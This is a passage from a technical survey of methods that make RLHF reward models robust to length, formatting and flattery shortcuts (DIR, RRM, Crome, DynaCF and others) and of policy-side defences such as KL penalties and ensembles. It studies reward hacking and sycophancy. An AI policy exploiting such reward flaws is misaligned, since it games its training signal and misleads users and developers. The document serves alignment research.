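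If compression discards context, accuracy on the reversals should fall before accuracy on other comparisons as β rises. It should also start falling at a lower β when reversals are rarer in training. If compression mainly removes shortcuts, a moderate β should improve accuracy on the reversals. Researchers could also check the representation directly by measuring how far the difference between the two responses' means moves when the context changes. Using the difference cancels any shift common to both responses.

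## Penalising dependence on length, format and flattery (DIR)

Debiasing via Information optimization for Reward Models (DIR) penalises only information about attributes that the developer names in advance, such as which of two responses is longer. InfoRM applies the same penalty to all information in the representation, whether it concerns a response's length or its correctness. Li and colleagues, who presented DIR at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, criticise InfoRM for not constraining any particular bias.

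According to *Patterning in Practice*, companies usually deal with such biases by collecting more preference pairs, then having people and models discard the ones that show the bias. DIR keeps the pairs and changes the loss. *ODIN* (2024) had already done this for length alone, by training one output layer to track length and another to be uncorrelated with it, then discarding the first before training the policy. But correlation captures only linear relationships, so it can be zero even when a score depends heavily on length, as when the score peaks at 300 words and falls off evenly on both sides. Mutual information would detect that dependence.

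### A lower bound and an upper bound

Let G be the reward gap between two responses, W the annotator's choice and B the named attribute. DIR aims to maximise

I(G; W) − λ · I(G; B).

Like InfoRM, DIR trains on bounds instead of the exact quantities. For the first term it uses the Barber–Agakov lower bound:

I(G; W) ≥ H(W) − average Bradley–Terry loss.

The bound follows from I(G; W) = H(W) − H(W | G). H(W | G) is the lowest average loss that any prediction of the label from the gap can achieve, so the loss of the model's own prediction, σ(G), is at least as high. When the two responses come in random order, H(W) is 0.693 nats. The length-only model of the invented dataset had a loss of 0.500, so its gaps carry at least 0.193 nats (0.278 bits) of information about the labels. Because the data fix H(W), raising the bound means lowering the loss, as ordinary training does. Only the second term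 of the objective can discourage the use of length.

For that term DIR uses the contrastive log-ratio upper bound, or CLUB. The reward gap comes from the difference D between the two responses' final representations, so it can't contain more information about the attribute than D does. A small classifier q tries to guess the attribute from D, which gives

I(G; B) ≤ I(D; B) ≤ average of log q(b | d) with true labels − average of log q(b | d) with shuffled labels.

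A shuffled label comes from another pair in the batch. Suppose the chosen response is longer in half of the pairs, and the classifier is right 90% of the time, with 90% confidence. Its average log-probability is −0.325 for the true labels and −1.204 for the shuffled ones, so the bound is the difference, 0.88 nats. This is well above the true information of 0.37 nats, but the bound falls to zero if D contains no information about which response is longer.

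The full loss is

loss = Bradley–Terry loss + λ · CLUB bound,

with λ = 1 in the main experiments. (The published equations give the penalty a minus sign, which would reward the bias, but the results fit the plus sign.)

Training raises the first bound, so it has to be a lower bound, which keeps the information about human preferences at or above it. An upper bound could rise while that information stayed the same. The unwanted information needs an upper bound because training pushes the bound down, which keeps the information at or below it, whereas a lower bound could fall while the bias remained.

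CLUB's guarantee depends on the classifier. One that always outputs 50% gives an estimate of zero even if the attribute can be predicted perfectly from D. *CLUB* (2020), which introduced the bound, claims only that the version with a learned classifier can either estimate the information reliably or remain a valid upper bound. DIR therefore retrains the classifier on every batch, at a learning rate 500 times that of the reward model. Training took 67 minutes instead of 50.

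### Why the penalty compares two responses

Li and colleagues have the classifier predict whether the chosen response is longer than the rejected one. Predicting the exact number of tokens from a compressed representation would be much harder.

Using the difference between the two responses' representations probably also preserves information about the prompt. A request for an essay leads to two long responses and a yes-or-no question to two short ones, so the length of a single response indicates what kind of request it answers. Penalising each representation separately would therefore push the network to discard information about the request. Taking the difference cancels out whatever the two representations share. Giving the classifier both representations side by side instead lowered accuracy on RewardBench's harder chat items from 83.6% to 78.9%, but raised safety accuracy by 1.2 points.

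The order of subtraction also matters. Suppose the chosen response is longer in 80% of pairs, and a perfect judge always prefers the chosen one. If the responses came in random order, the judge's preference would carry 0.278 bits of information about which was longer, so the penalty would discourage correct judgements. DIR always subtracts the rejected response from the chosen one, so the perfect judge's preference is the same for every pair and carries no information about length. The preference of a judge who only compares lengths would carry 0.722 bits. However, the classifier's input is the whole of D, so a model can still be penalised for length information that doesn't affect its preference.

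With a yes-or-no label, mutual information loses some of its advantage over correlation. If a score peaks at 300 words and the responses lie evenly on both sides of the peak, the longer response in a pair scores higher half the time, so the label, like correlation, doesn't show that the score depends on length.

### Results on the three biases

To test DIR on length bias, Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the Skywork preference data, in which chosen responses are shorter on average. The ordinary reward model still tended to score longer responses higher on RM-Bench, with a correlation of 0.533 between length and score. DIR reduced the correlation to 0.468, the lowest of the methods compared but still strong.

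Part of that correlation may come from differences between prompts, which don't affect preferences, so a pooled figure can be misleading. When Lamparth and colleagues applied the correction from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* to five reward models, the average size of the pooled correlation on AlpacaEval fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within individual prompts, however, the four strongest models now favoured shorter responses, three of them by more than they had originally favoured longer ones.

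On RM-Bench, raising λ from 1 to 10 increased DIR's accuracy from 47.9% to 64.4% on hard comparisons, where the wrong response has the more elaborate style. Accuracy fell from 88.9% to 74.9% on easy comparisons, where the right response has the more elaborate style. The average over all three difficulty levels stayed at about 70%. A model unaffected by style would do equally well on hard and easy comparisons, so the smaller gap between them shows that the stronger penalty reduced the bias. However, accuracy on RewardBench also dropped substantially.

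To test for format bias, the researchers started with 71,600 preference pairs and added a small number of false examples, in which a response with bold type or a list beat the same response without it. These made up 0.7% and 1.4% of the training pairs. The table shows how often each reward model then preferred the formatted version; 50% is ideal.

| Training | Bold preferred | List preferred |
|---|---|---|
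| Ordinary | 89.0% | 92.5% |
| Ordinary, format-biased pairs removed | 49.0% | 52.5% |
| Format decoupling (penalises correlation) | 50.5% | 53.0% |
| DIR | 51.2% | 52.0% |

All three remedies worked, but they differed in their effect on accuracy. Removing the biased pairs lowered accuracy in every RewardBench category, by 4 to 8 points. DIR raised it by 6 to 9 points in three categories and lowered it by 5 in the fourth.

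The flattery experiment used a planted phrase, "Yes, you are right." In the most heavily altered version of the data, 80% of pairs contained the phrase, and in 70% of those it was in the chosen response. The researchers then added it to the rejected responses in a test set. Accuracy was 79.7% with ordinary training, 84.0% with InfoRM and 86.2% with DIR. DIR was the most accurate on this test for eight of the nine versions of the data.

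Developers can penalise several attributes at once by giving each its own classifier, but the penalties can interfere with each other. When 40% of pairs contained the phrase, penalising flattery alone raised accuracy on the same kind of test from 82.6% to 88.6%. Adding the length penalty lowered it to 84.4%, although the combination did best on RM-Bench.

This test covers only a small part of sycophancy, because the planted phrase is a fixed string that a classifier can spot without the prompt. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses prompts that contain a misconception and compares the average reward of 64 responses that agree with it to that of 64 responses that correct it. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average reward on a significant share of prompts. Labelling such pairs for DIR would require reading the prompt to identify which response agrees with the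 user.

### Methods that do not name the bias

CausalRM, from *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, doesn't need a list of biases. It splits features into two groups and calculates the reward from only the first. It trains an adversarial output layer to predict preferences from the second group, but reverses the sign of that layer's gradient before it reaches the features, which trains them to make the prediction harder. Both groups also have a compression penalty like InfoRM's, and a decoder is trained to reconstruct the language model's original representation from the two together.

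On preference pairs from outside the training data, CausalRM averaged 85.6% accuracy in mathematics and 62.3% in dialogue, compared with 83.0% and 59.7% for a standard model. The average score it gave mathematical solutions barely changed with their length. On Anthropic's dialogue prompts, the policy trained with CausalRM won 54.8% of comparisons against the standard model's policy, lost 12.1% and tied the rest.

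However, the objective doesn't clearly put artefacts in the second group. If longer responses win 80% of the time, length helps the adversary predict preferences, so training pushes length out of that group. The decoder still needs length to reconstruct the representation, so length has to go in the first group, which determines the reward. CausalRM is measurably more robust than the standard model, but separating causes from artefacts may not be the reason.

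*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* relies on sparsity. Its model, BNRM, calculates the reward as

r(x, y) = Σₖ θₖ(x, y) · Φₖ,

where θₖ is the strength of factor k in a particular response and Φₖ is the weight of that factor for all responses. Neither can be negative. BNRM treats both as uncertain quantities, and a small penalty keeps them close to prior distributions that favour values near zero. A response should therefore activate only a few factors, and factors that often mislead should receive almost no weight.

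With a 2-billion-parameter model, BNRM reduced the correlation between length and reward on RM-Bench's hard comparisons from 0.488 to 0.123. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 64.5% to 72.5% with 40,000 training pairs, and from 68.2% to 73.2% with 400,000. With a strong 8-billion-parameter reward model as the starting point, accuracy rose only from 93.1% to 93.6%. Sparsity doesn't identify artefacts, because a length factor can remain among the few factors kept if length predicts the labels well.

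### What the policies gained

DIR and BNRM trained policies from the same two language models, with prompts from the same dataset. BNRM's published average for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is 75.0% and DIR's is 66.2%, but DIR's includes a difficult ninth test that BNRM's omits. The table gives averages recalculated over the eight tests they share, with and without TriviaQA and Race. Those two test factual knowledge and reading comprehension, and scores on them varied by up to 41 points between methods.

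| Reward used | Instruct model, eight tests | Instruct model, six tests | SFT model, eight tests | SFT model, six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 67.5% | 73.5% | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| Ordinary (Skywork) | 67.5% | 72.9% | 62.8% | 61.7% |
| Ordinary with length penalty | 65.9% | 66.9% | 62.6% | 62.1% |
| InfoRM | 67.4% | 73.9% | 62.0% | 61.5% |
| DIR | 71.0% | 75.0% | 64.9% | 64.4% |
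| BNRM | 75.0% | 74.1% | 62.3% | 61.3% |

The SFT model had learned to follow instructions but had no earlier preference training. BNRM's large lead on the Instruct model comes entirely from TriviaQA and Race. Such jumps more likely reflect how the policy presents its answers than new knowledge, since neither method teaches facts. DIR's gains are smaller but appear with both models.

DIR also reduced padding. On ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests, the policy trained with DIR beat the Instruct model 54.3% of the time, while the average response length fell from 754 to 679 tokens. The policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 19.7%, compared with 13.2% for the best alternative tested.

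The IFEval results are the most relevant to whether the reward model uses the prompt, because IFEval checks whether responses follow explicit instructions. DIR raised compliance from 72.8% to 78.0% for the Instruct model and from 44.9% to 52.3% for the SFT model. The reward model may have learned more from the prompt because length was less useful as a shortcut. But the policy also receives the instructions, and it may break fewer of them because it pads its responses less, regardless of what the reward model learned.

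### When a named attribute is the right one to use

DIR requires the developer to decide in advance which attributes shouldn't count, but whether extra length helps depends on the prompt. DIR can allow for this in principle, because the final representation could record how well a response's length suits the request without revealing which response is longer. However, the model still has to learn this from preference labels, and the penalty doesn't help it do so.

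Thoroughness is harder to separate from length. If some responses win because they include a step the other response omits, and others win because they avoid an error, knowing why a response won helps predict which response is longer. The penalty then discourages the model from representing that a response was more complete, even when the annotator valued completeness.

Agreement with the user poses the same problem, since users are sometimes right. *One Bias After Another* tested removing an "agreement" direction from reward models' representations, and measured how often a user's wrong answer swayed a model that would otherwise judge correctly. Removing the direction lowered this rate from 30.5% to 17.7% for one Skywork model on one set of questions, but raised it from 75.6% to 88.7% for an AllenAI model on school mathematics.

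Penalising the listed attributes can also make unlisted ones more important. When Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty while training a policy, the average response fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the policy also expressed more confidence and its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 56% to 41%. They attribute this to the pressure to raise the reward moving from length to confidence. DIR acts on the reward model instead, so it may not have this effect, but testing length alone could not rule it out. Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias, and none reported enough about the trained policy's other attributes to show that a bias had disappeared rather than moved to another attribute.

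### Removing artefacts does not add context

A reward model can be free of every listed bias and still ignore the prompt. Suppose two users ask for a dinner suggestion. One doesn't eat meat, and the other is allergic to nuts. A debiased model gives two possible responses these scores:

| Response | User who doesn't eat meat | User allergic to nuts |
|---|---|---|
| Roast chicken with lemon and thyme. | 1.2 | 1.2 |
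| Lentil curry with cashews and rice. | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The responses are six words each, with no special formatting or flattery, so they don't differ on any of DIR's attributes. The model scores the chicken higher for both users, perhaps because roast dinners were often preferred in its training data, but that ranking is right only for the second user. If β is 0.1, training a policy on these scores multiplies the odds of the chicken over the curry by e^5, or about 148, for both users.

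Adding "roast dinner" to the list of biases would not solve this. It would weaken a preference that happens to be right for the second user, and training would still not push the model to take either user's diet into account. A larger λ cannot help either. As with InfoRM, if each training response occurs with only one prompt, a model that ignores the prompt can match the total loss of one that uses it.

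Conversely, a reward model could subtract 3 points from any dinner the user can't eat and still add a point for every extra fifty words. It would choose correctly between the chicken and the curry for both users, but a curry recipe with 200 words of padding would score 4 points more than the same recipe without it. DIR targets the bonus for padding. To teach the first model about diets, developers would need training examples in which the better dinner depends on the user.

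## Training on mismatched prompts and rewritten answers

In ordinary preference data, the better response rarely depends on the prompt, but developers can build pairs where it does from data they already have. RRM (robust reward model) trains the reward model on responses written for other prompts. Crome adds responses that a language model has rewritten to be better or worse in one respect. DynaCF uses rewritten responses only to decide how much weight to give each original pair in training.

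### How RRM builds new comparisons

Liu and colleagues start from a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The prompt and the two responses determine a signal S, which measures how much better one response answers the prompt than the other, while the artefacts A depend only on the responses. An arrow runs from S to the annotator's choice C, and another may run from A to C. They aim to train a reward model as if the arrow from A to C did not exist. Without that arrow, A gives no further information about C once S is known, so useful training data would keep S fixed while A varies.

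RRM approximates this with three rules. If both responses belong to the prompt, RRM keeps the human label. If only one belongs to it, that response wins. If neither does, they tie. The table applies these rules to two pairs from the invented dataset.

| Responses compared | Winner for "How do I boil an egg?" | Winner for "Is Canberra the capital of Australia? One word, please." |
|---|---|---|
| "Boil water…" and "Heat it." | "Boil water…" (human label) | Tie |
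| "Yes." and "Yes, and Parliament…" | Tie | "Yes." (human label) |
| "Boil water…" and "Yes." | "Boil water…" | "Yes." |
| "Boil water…" and "Yes, and Parliament…" | "Boil water…" | "Yes, and Parliament…" |
| "Heat it." and "Yes." | "Heat it." | "Yes." |
| "Heat it." and "Yes, and Parliament…" | "Heat it." | "Yes, and Parliament…" |

Two human comparisons have become twelve. In the last four rows, the winner changes with the prompt, so a score that ignores the prompt can do no better there than guessing. Such a score has an average loss of at least 0.65 over all twelve comparisons, close to the 0.693 of a model that scores all answers equally. A score that uses the prompt can approach 0.12, which comes entirely from the ties.

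In the full method, Liu and colleagues shuffle the dataset twice, which gives each prompt four borrowed responses. This adds eight mismatched comparisons and six ties to every human comparison. With so many prompts, the same two responses are rarely compared under both of their own prompts, but the argument still holds on average. Every response wins four mismatched comparisons under its own prompt and loses four under other prompts. So if a score depends only on the response, its gaps across these comparisons add up to zero. Because the Bradley–Terry loss is a convex function of the gap, its average is then at least log 2, the loss from guessing. Length, bold type and every other response-only feature are therefore useless for this task. Unlike DIR, the method doesn't require the developer to name these features.

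### Extra data as a regularizer

Up to a constant factor, training on the enlarged dataset minimises

loss = Bradley–Terry loss on human pairs + λ · (average loss on added comparisons),

where λ is the number of added comparisons divided by the number of human pairs. Liu and colleagues had 700,000 human pairs and kept about 1.7 million added comparisons, so λ was about 2.4. The added data therefore does the job of a regularizer, and the developer sets its weight by choosing how much to add.

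For a prompt x with its own response y and a borrowed response y′, the loss on a mismatched comparison is

−log [ e^r(x, y) / ( e^r(x, y) + e^r(x, y′) ) ].

This is the contrastive formula from the discussion of DARM, with two candidates and the reward as the critic, except that the candidates are responses instead of prompts. It gives the bound

I(X; Y) ≥ log 2 − average loss on mismatched comparisons.

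The information on the left is fixed by the data. Training raises the estimate on the right, which can exceed zero only if the score reflects how well a response fits its prompt. Adding an offset that depends only on the prompt can't inflate the estimate.

The estimate can't exceed log 2, or 1 bit, and a model can get close to that by recognising the topic alone. At an average loss of 0.05, the estimate is at 93% of its maximum. The simple model that subtracts a penalty M from off-topic responses and otherwise ignores the prompt gets every mismatched comparison right if M is large enough, however large a bonus it gives for length. Mismatched comparisons therefore don't force a model to use the prompt when both responses are on topic.

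Ties address part of this problem. For a gap g between two borrowed responses, the loss is

−½ · [ log σ(g) + log σ(−g) ] ≈ log 2 + g²/8 for small g.

Both responses are off topic, so the topic penalty cancels from g. A length bonus remains in g, and the loss shrinks it. But the loss also shrinks preferences that should hold under any prompt, such as the preference for coherent text.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that random mismatches are also easy for models that have never trained on them. Liu and colleagues ran an ordinary reward model on half of their added comparisons, kept only those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2, and discarded the rest, about two-thirds. Many of those they kept may have been ties, since ordinary training doesn't teach a model to score two off-topic responses equally.

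Pairing prompts with responses borrowed from similar prompts, such as a child's question about tides with an oceanographer's explanation, would teach the reward model finer distinctions. But the more similar the prompts are, the less safe it is to assume that a prompt's own response is better than the borrowed one. For example, a response to "What causes tides?" may answer "Explain tides" better than that prompt's own rejected response does. Borrowing responses at random avoids most of these errors, but it mainly teaches the model to check whether a response is on topic.

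### What RRM changed

Liu and colleagues trained a pairwise model with 9 billion parameters, which reads both responses together and outputs the probability that one is better. The training target for a tie is therefore 50%. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Most of the gain came from the harder chat items, where accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6%. We would expect this because some of the rejected responses in those items answer a different prompt. Accuracy on reasoning items fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

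The effect on policies was larger. With best-of-64, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 40.5% to 62.8%, while the average response shrank from 2,992 to 1,770 characters. With DPO, the win rate rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. ODIN, which corrects only for length, reached 48.3% and did slightly better than RRM on MT-Bench (8.39 against 8.31). Much of RRM's benefit may therefore come from removing length bias.

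Leaving out the ties made little difference. Without them, the DPO policy had a length-controlled win rate of 51.7%, equally short responses, and a higher MT-Bench score of 8.44. The mismatched comparisons evidently reduced length bias by themselves, although a reward model could in principle have satisfied them just by penalizing off-topic responses.

The filter may explain why. If an ordinary reward model scores long responses higher, the borrowed responses it mistakenly scores highly will tend to be long, and the filter keeps those comparisons. About 60% of chosen responses in the original data were longer than the rejected ones, but in the filtered RRM data, chosen responses were shorter on average. The filter seems to have focused a general augmentation on the ordinary model's own biases.

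### Why later comparisons disagree on safety

Three later papers used RRM as a baseline. Mao and colleagues did so when testing their selection of training pairs. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) compared RRM with their method, Crome, using both pairwise and Bradley–Terry models. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared RRM with their method, CARP. The table gives accuracy on two categories of RewardBench.

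| Source | Reward model | Safety: ordinary / RRM | Reasoning: ordinary / RRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Gemma 9B, pairwise | 78.5% / 83.9% | 94.6% / 90.6% |
| Liu and colleagues | Gemma 2B, pairwise | 72.7% / 72.7% | 72.3% / 70.1% |
| Mao and colleagues | Llama 8B, Bradley–Terry | 67% / 75% | 78% / 82% |
| Mao and colleagues | Mistral 7B, Bradley–Terry | 60% / 65% | 69% / 70% |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Gemma 9B, pairwise | 77.5% / 74.7% | 85.9% / 87.3% |
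| Srivastava and colleagues | Gemma 9B, Bradley–Terry | 69.3% / 73.1% | 91.2% / 94.4% |
| Lu and colleagues | Gemma 9B, Bradley–Terry | 89.7% / 81.0% | 82.9% / 91.4% |
| Lu and colleagues | Gemma 2B, Bradley–Terry | 83.2% / 68.9% | 66.2% / 79.5% |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the ordinary models. The 9-billion-parameter RRM models of Liu and colleagues and of Lu and colleagues score similarly, with 83.9% and 81.0% on safety and 90.6% and 91.4% on reasoning. Their ordinary models differ by 11 points on safety and 12 on reasoning, with each team's model ahead on one measure. Both teams started from the same Gemma model and used the same collection of 700,000 preference pairs, although Lu and colleagues used only a tenth of it. Whether RRM appears to raise or lower safety at this size therefore depends largely on which ordinary model it is compared with.

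That doesn't explain the drop within Lu and colleagues' own experiment, where RRM judged about 65 fewer of the 740 safety pairs correctly with the larger model and 106 fewer with the smaller one. RRM's labels are a plausible cause. Suppose RRM pairs a prompt about boiling eggs with two responses to a request for help with a burglary, one a refusal and the other a detailed plan. It labels them a tie, although most people would want the refusal to score higher whatever the prompt. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

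They also point out that RRM reuses rejected responses as winners. For the burglary request, the detailed plan is labeled better than an egg recipe taken from another prompt, so the model learns to prefer harmful help to a harmless but irrelevant answer. The plan may even be labeled better than a refusal taken from another prompt that would have been the right answer, because stock refusals suit most harmful requests. That is also why stock refusals conflict with CARP's fidelity to the prompt. Such comparisons should be rare in their data, where the one dedicated safety dataset supplies about 3% of the pairs. They suggest using a separate safety model to filter them out.

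Lu and colleagues may have made the problem worse by the way they handled ties. The standard Bradley–Terry loss has no label for a tie, so they penalised the square of the reward gap. At a gap of 3, the squared penalty has a gradient of 6, while the logistic tie loss has a gradient of 0.45 and cannot exceed 0.5 at any gap. If both terms have the same weight, the squared penalty pushes about 13 times as hard against a preference this strong for a refusal.

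This can't be the whole explanation, because Srivastava and colleagues' pairwise model handles ties naturally and also lost 2.8 points on safety. The Bradley–Terry architecture doesn't explain the loss either, since safety rose in the other three Bradley–Terry comparisons in the table. A direct test would be to train the same model without ties, with logistic ties and with squared ties, and to report RewardBench's refusal pairs separately from the pairs where the preferred response answers a harmless question.

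Mao and colleagues object more generally that RRM's training on mismatched pairs disturbs meaningful preferences. Their own method updates the model only on human comparisons. RRM's lower reasoning scores in the original experiments fit this objection, but its higher scores in most later comparisons do not.

### Crome: changing one quality at a time

Srivastava and colleagues argue that mismatched responses give a model only a basic sense of relevance. To teach it to compare two relevant responses, their method, Crome, uses Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, to list five attributes that should determine quality, such as factuality. Gemini then rewrites responses to be better or worse on one attribute, changing as little else as possible. The reward model is trained to prefer the improved version to the original and the original to the degraded version.

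For example, a degraded version of "Air molecules scatter blue light more than red" could be "Air molecules scatter red light more than blue." The two sentences have the same length, tone and topic, so a reward model can lower its loss on this pair only by recognising the error. Pairing them with a random prompt, such as a question about eggs, could not teach this because both answers would be equally irrelevant.

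Rewriting often changes more than the intended attribute, however. A clearer explanation may also be longer, so the model could learn to reward length from the very examples meant to teach clarity. Crome doesn't edit such artefacts directly. It places the two responses under an unrelated question and labels them a tie, as RRM does. The difference in length is still there, but the clearer explanation no longer helps the user, so the model learns to ignore both differences in that context. The objective is

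loss = Bradley–Terry loss on human and rewritten pairs + λ · (tie loss),

with λ = 1. (The published equation has the opposite sign on the tie loss, which would reward large gaps.)

Srivastava and colleagues also tried ties that vary the artefacts. Some pair a response with its paraphrase, and others rewrite the rejected response to match the substance of the chosen one while keeping its own style. Every kind of tie worked better than training on the quality rewrites alone. Ties that used unrelated questions gave the best result on RewardBench, while those that matched the substance worked best on reWordBench. The latter benchmark alters RewardBench items in ways meant to preserve their meaning, such as paraphrasing them or adding spaces around punctuation.

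The table gives the average accuracy of 9-billion-parameter models trained with or without augmentation on UltraFeedback, a set of about 60,000 preference pairs.

| Training | RewardBench: pairwise / Bradley–Terry | reWordBench: pairwise / Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2% / 79.1% | 60.0% / 61.5% |
| RRM | 82.5% / 83.5% | 64.7% / 65.7% |
| Crome | 87.8% / 85.5% | 72.7% / 69.8% |

Crome's largest gains over RRM were on safety, where it led by 12.4 points with the pairwise model and 10.9 with the Bradley–Terry model. RRM did better on the harder chat items with the Bradley–Terry model, 69.2% to 65.8%, perhaps because more of RRM's added data involves choosing an on-topic response over an off-topic one. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, Crome was about half a point less accurate than ordinary training. Its advantage appears only when the test differs from the training data, which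 is consistent with it relying less on that dataset's quirks.

Part of Crome's gain over RRM, however, seems to come from learning from a stronger model. RRM recombines existing responses, whereas Crome uses examples written by Gemini, which add information about which statements are accurate and which replies are safe. When Srivastava and colleagues used Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion parameters, to write the examples instead, Crome's lead over RRM on RewardBench with the pairwise model fell from 5.3 to 2.6 points.

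Crome's theory shows that the error in the learned reward grows only with the logarithm of the number of artefacts, so a model can tolerate many unnamed ones. But the proof also has a gap, because it assumes that changing a real quality leaves the artefacts unchanged. Rewriting a response tends to change some artefacts too, which is why Crome needs its ties.

In best-of-N selection on harmful prompts from WildGuardTest, a safety benchmark, the share of successful attacks with 32 samples was 42.1% for the ordinary reward model, 41.7% for RRM and 39.4% for Crome. Crome was the safest of the three, but its rate was 32.2% with only two samples, so stronger selection by its score made the chosen responses less safe.

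### DynaCF: giving less weight to fragile preferences

Rewritten responses can also help without becoming training examples. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses them to measure how much the reward model's preference depends on surface features, then gives less weight to pairs where it depends on them heavily. Simple rules rewrite the chosen response with plainer formatting, less verbosity or fewer stock phrases. Automatic checks discard rewrites that differ too much from the original or, in mathematics and code, lose elements such as numbers.

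Let m be the reward gap in the original pair and m′ the gap after a rewrite of the chosen response. The sensitivity of the pair is

s = average of |m − m′| + μ · (share of rewrites with m′ < 0),

where μ sets an extra penalty for rewrites that reverse the preference. The pair's weight in the Bradley–Terry loss is

w = max(0.1, 1 − s).

Suppose the gap is 2.0 and two rewrites change it to 1.8 and 1.6. The average shift is 0.3, so the pair keeps a weight of 0.7. If a gap of 0.9 changes to 0.3 and −0.2, the average shift is 0.85, so the weight is at most 0.15. The penalty for the reversal can lower it to the minimum of 0.1.

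DynaCF tolerates bad rewrites better than a tie label does. If a rule accidentally deletes a useful sentence, a tie between the two versions would train the model to treat the sentence as worthless, whereas DynaCF would only give one human label less weight. But DynaCF doesn't directly train the model against the shortcut. It also reduces what the model learns about accuracy from pairs whose chosen response is both better formatted and more accurate.

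The weight also depends on the scale of the scores. A pair whose gap falls from 10 to 9 gets the minimum weight, even though the model still strongly prefers the same answer, while a pair whose gap falls from 0.5 to 0.1 gets 0.6, even though most of the gap is gone. Bradley–Terry training keeps widening gaps, so more pairs could reach the minimum late in training even if the model doesn't rely on surface features any more than before. Dividing the shifts by a typical gap would avoid this.

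Liu, Miao and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3 on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench.

| Model and training | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary | 91.3% | 41.3% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1% | 50.0% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary | 90.3% | 49.8% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4% | 54.4% | 74.2% |

DynaCF raised accuracy on hard comparisons by 8.7 and 4.6 points and barely changed it on easy ones, whereas the strongest DIR penalty improved accuracy on hard comparisons but lowered it on easy ones. The smaller model still did no better than guessing on hard comparisons. The larger model gained little elsewhere, with its RewardBench 2 score rising from 67.9% to 68.0%. The experiments compare DynaCF with ordinary training but not with RRM or Crome, and they don't test policies.

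The timing of the measurements strongly affected accuracy on hard comparisons. Ordinary training of the 4-billion-parameter model gave 41.3%. Computing the weights once before training lowered this to 38.5%, and computing them once after a short warm-up gave 40.2%. Updating them periodically raised accuracy to between 44.1% and 48.4%, with more frequent updates giving better results, and the full method reached 50.0%. According to the team, a model has not yet formed its shortcuts before training, so early measurements reduce the weight of the wrong pairs.

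DynaCF never changes the prompt, so it can't detect a preference that depends on the content of a response but ignores what the user asked for. In the earlier dinner example, plainer formatting would not change the gap between the roast chicken and the lentil curry, so the pair would keep its full weight. Borrowing prompts at random, as RRM does, seldom helps either, because it usually pairs both dinners with a prompt that has nothing to do with food.

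## Defences applied during policy training or at scoring time

Developers can also defend against reward hacking without changing how the reward model learns. They can keep the policy close to its starting point, combine several scores, ignore small differences between scores, or have a language model write scoring criteria for each prompt. Some of these defences limit the harm from context neglect, but none removes its cause.

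### What the KL penalty limits

The most common defence is the KL penalty, which subtracts β · KL(policy, reference model) from the average reward. The policy that maximizes this penalized reward multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by e^(r(x, y)/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Because the reference model's probabilities depend on the prompt, the penalty preserves some dependence on context even if the reward has none.

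Suppose that, for the earlier user who doesn't eat meat, the reference model suggests the lentil curry 95% of the time and the roast chicken 5%, and the reward model scores the chicken 0.5 higher for everyone. With β at 0.1, the odds of the chicken rise by a factor of 148, and the trained policy suggests it 89% of the time. With β at 0.5, the odds rise by a factor of only 2.7, and the policy still suggests the curry 87% of the time. But the larger β also limits real improvements, since the odds of a response that really is better by 0.5 rise by the same factor of 2.7.

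*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) analyses the general case. Let E(x, y) be the learned reward minus the true one. Compared with training on the true reward, training on the learned reward multiplies each response's probability by e^(E/β) and then rescales. Halving β squares this factor. The factor grows exponentially with the error and with 1/β. Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that the loss in true reward does too, but the loss levels off once the policy almost always gives the overrated response.

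The penalty applies equally to all drift, whether or not the reward is right. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a "last-resort hedge", because it limits how far the policy can follow a faulty reward but doesn't correct the reward.

In best-of-N, the number of samples sets a similar limit. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) gives an upper bound on how far best-of-N can drift from the original policy. Measured as KL divergence, the bound is log N − (N − 1)/N, or 1.2 nats for 8 samples and 2.5 for 32. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that DPO and two common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, fell well short of the highest reward possible for a given amount of drift. Best-of-N came close to it, which is an advantage only if the reward is accurate.

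Other penalties can replace KL. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) penalises large training gradients. When the strength of each compared method was tuned, this penalty usually gave the best policy, and its lead was clearest when the reward model was weak. With the strongest reward model, periodically resetting the reference model worked slightly better. Like the latent-space penalty of Miao and colleagues, the gradient penalty changes which kinds of drift training discourages, but not what the reward measures.

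### Ensembles and weight averaging

Averaging the scores of several reward models helps if the models make different mistakes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a larger "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and found that ensembles reduced over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and reached a less optimistic conclusion.

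Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. The 25 reward models at each size had almost the same accuracy on held-out preference pairs. But when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses from a policy, they gave the top score to different responses more than half the time.

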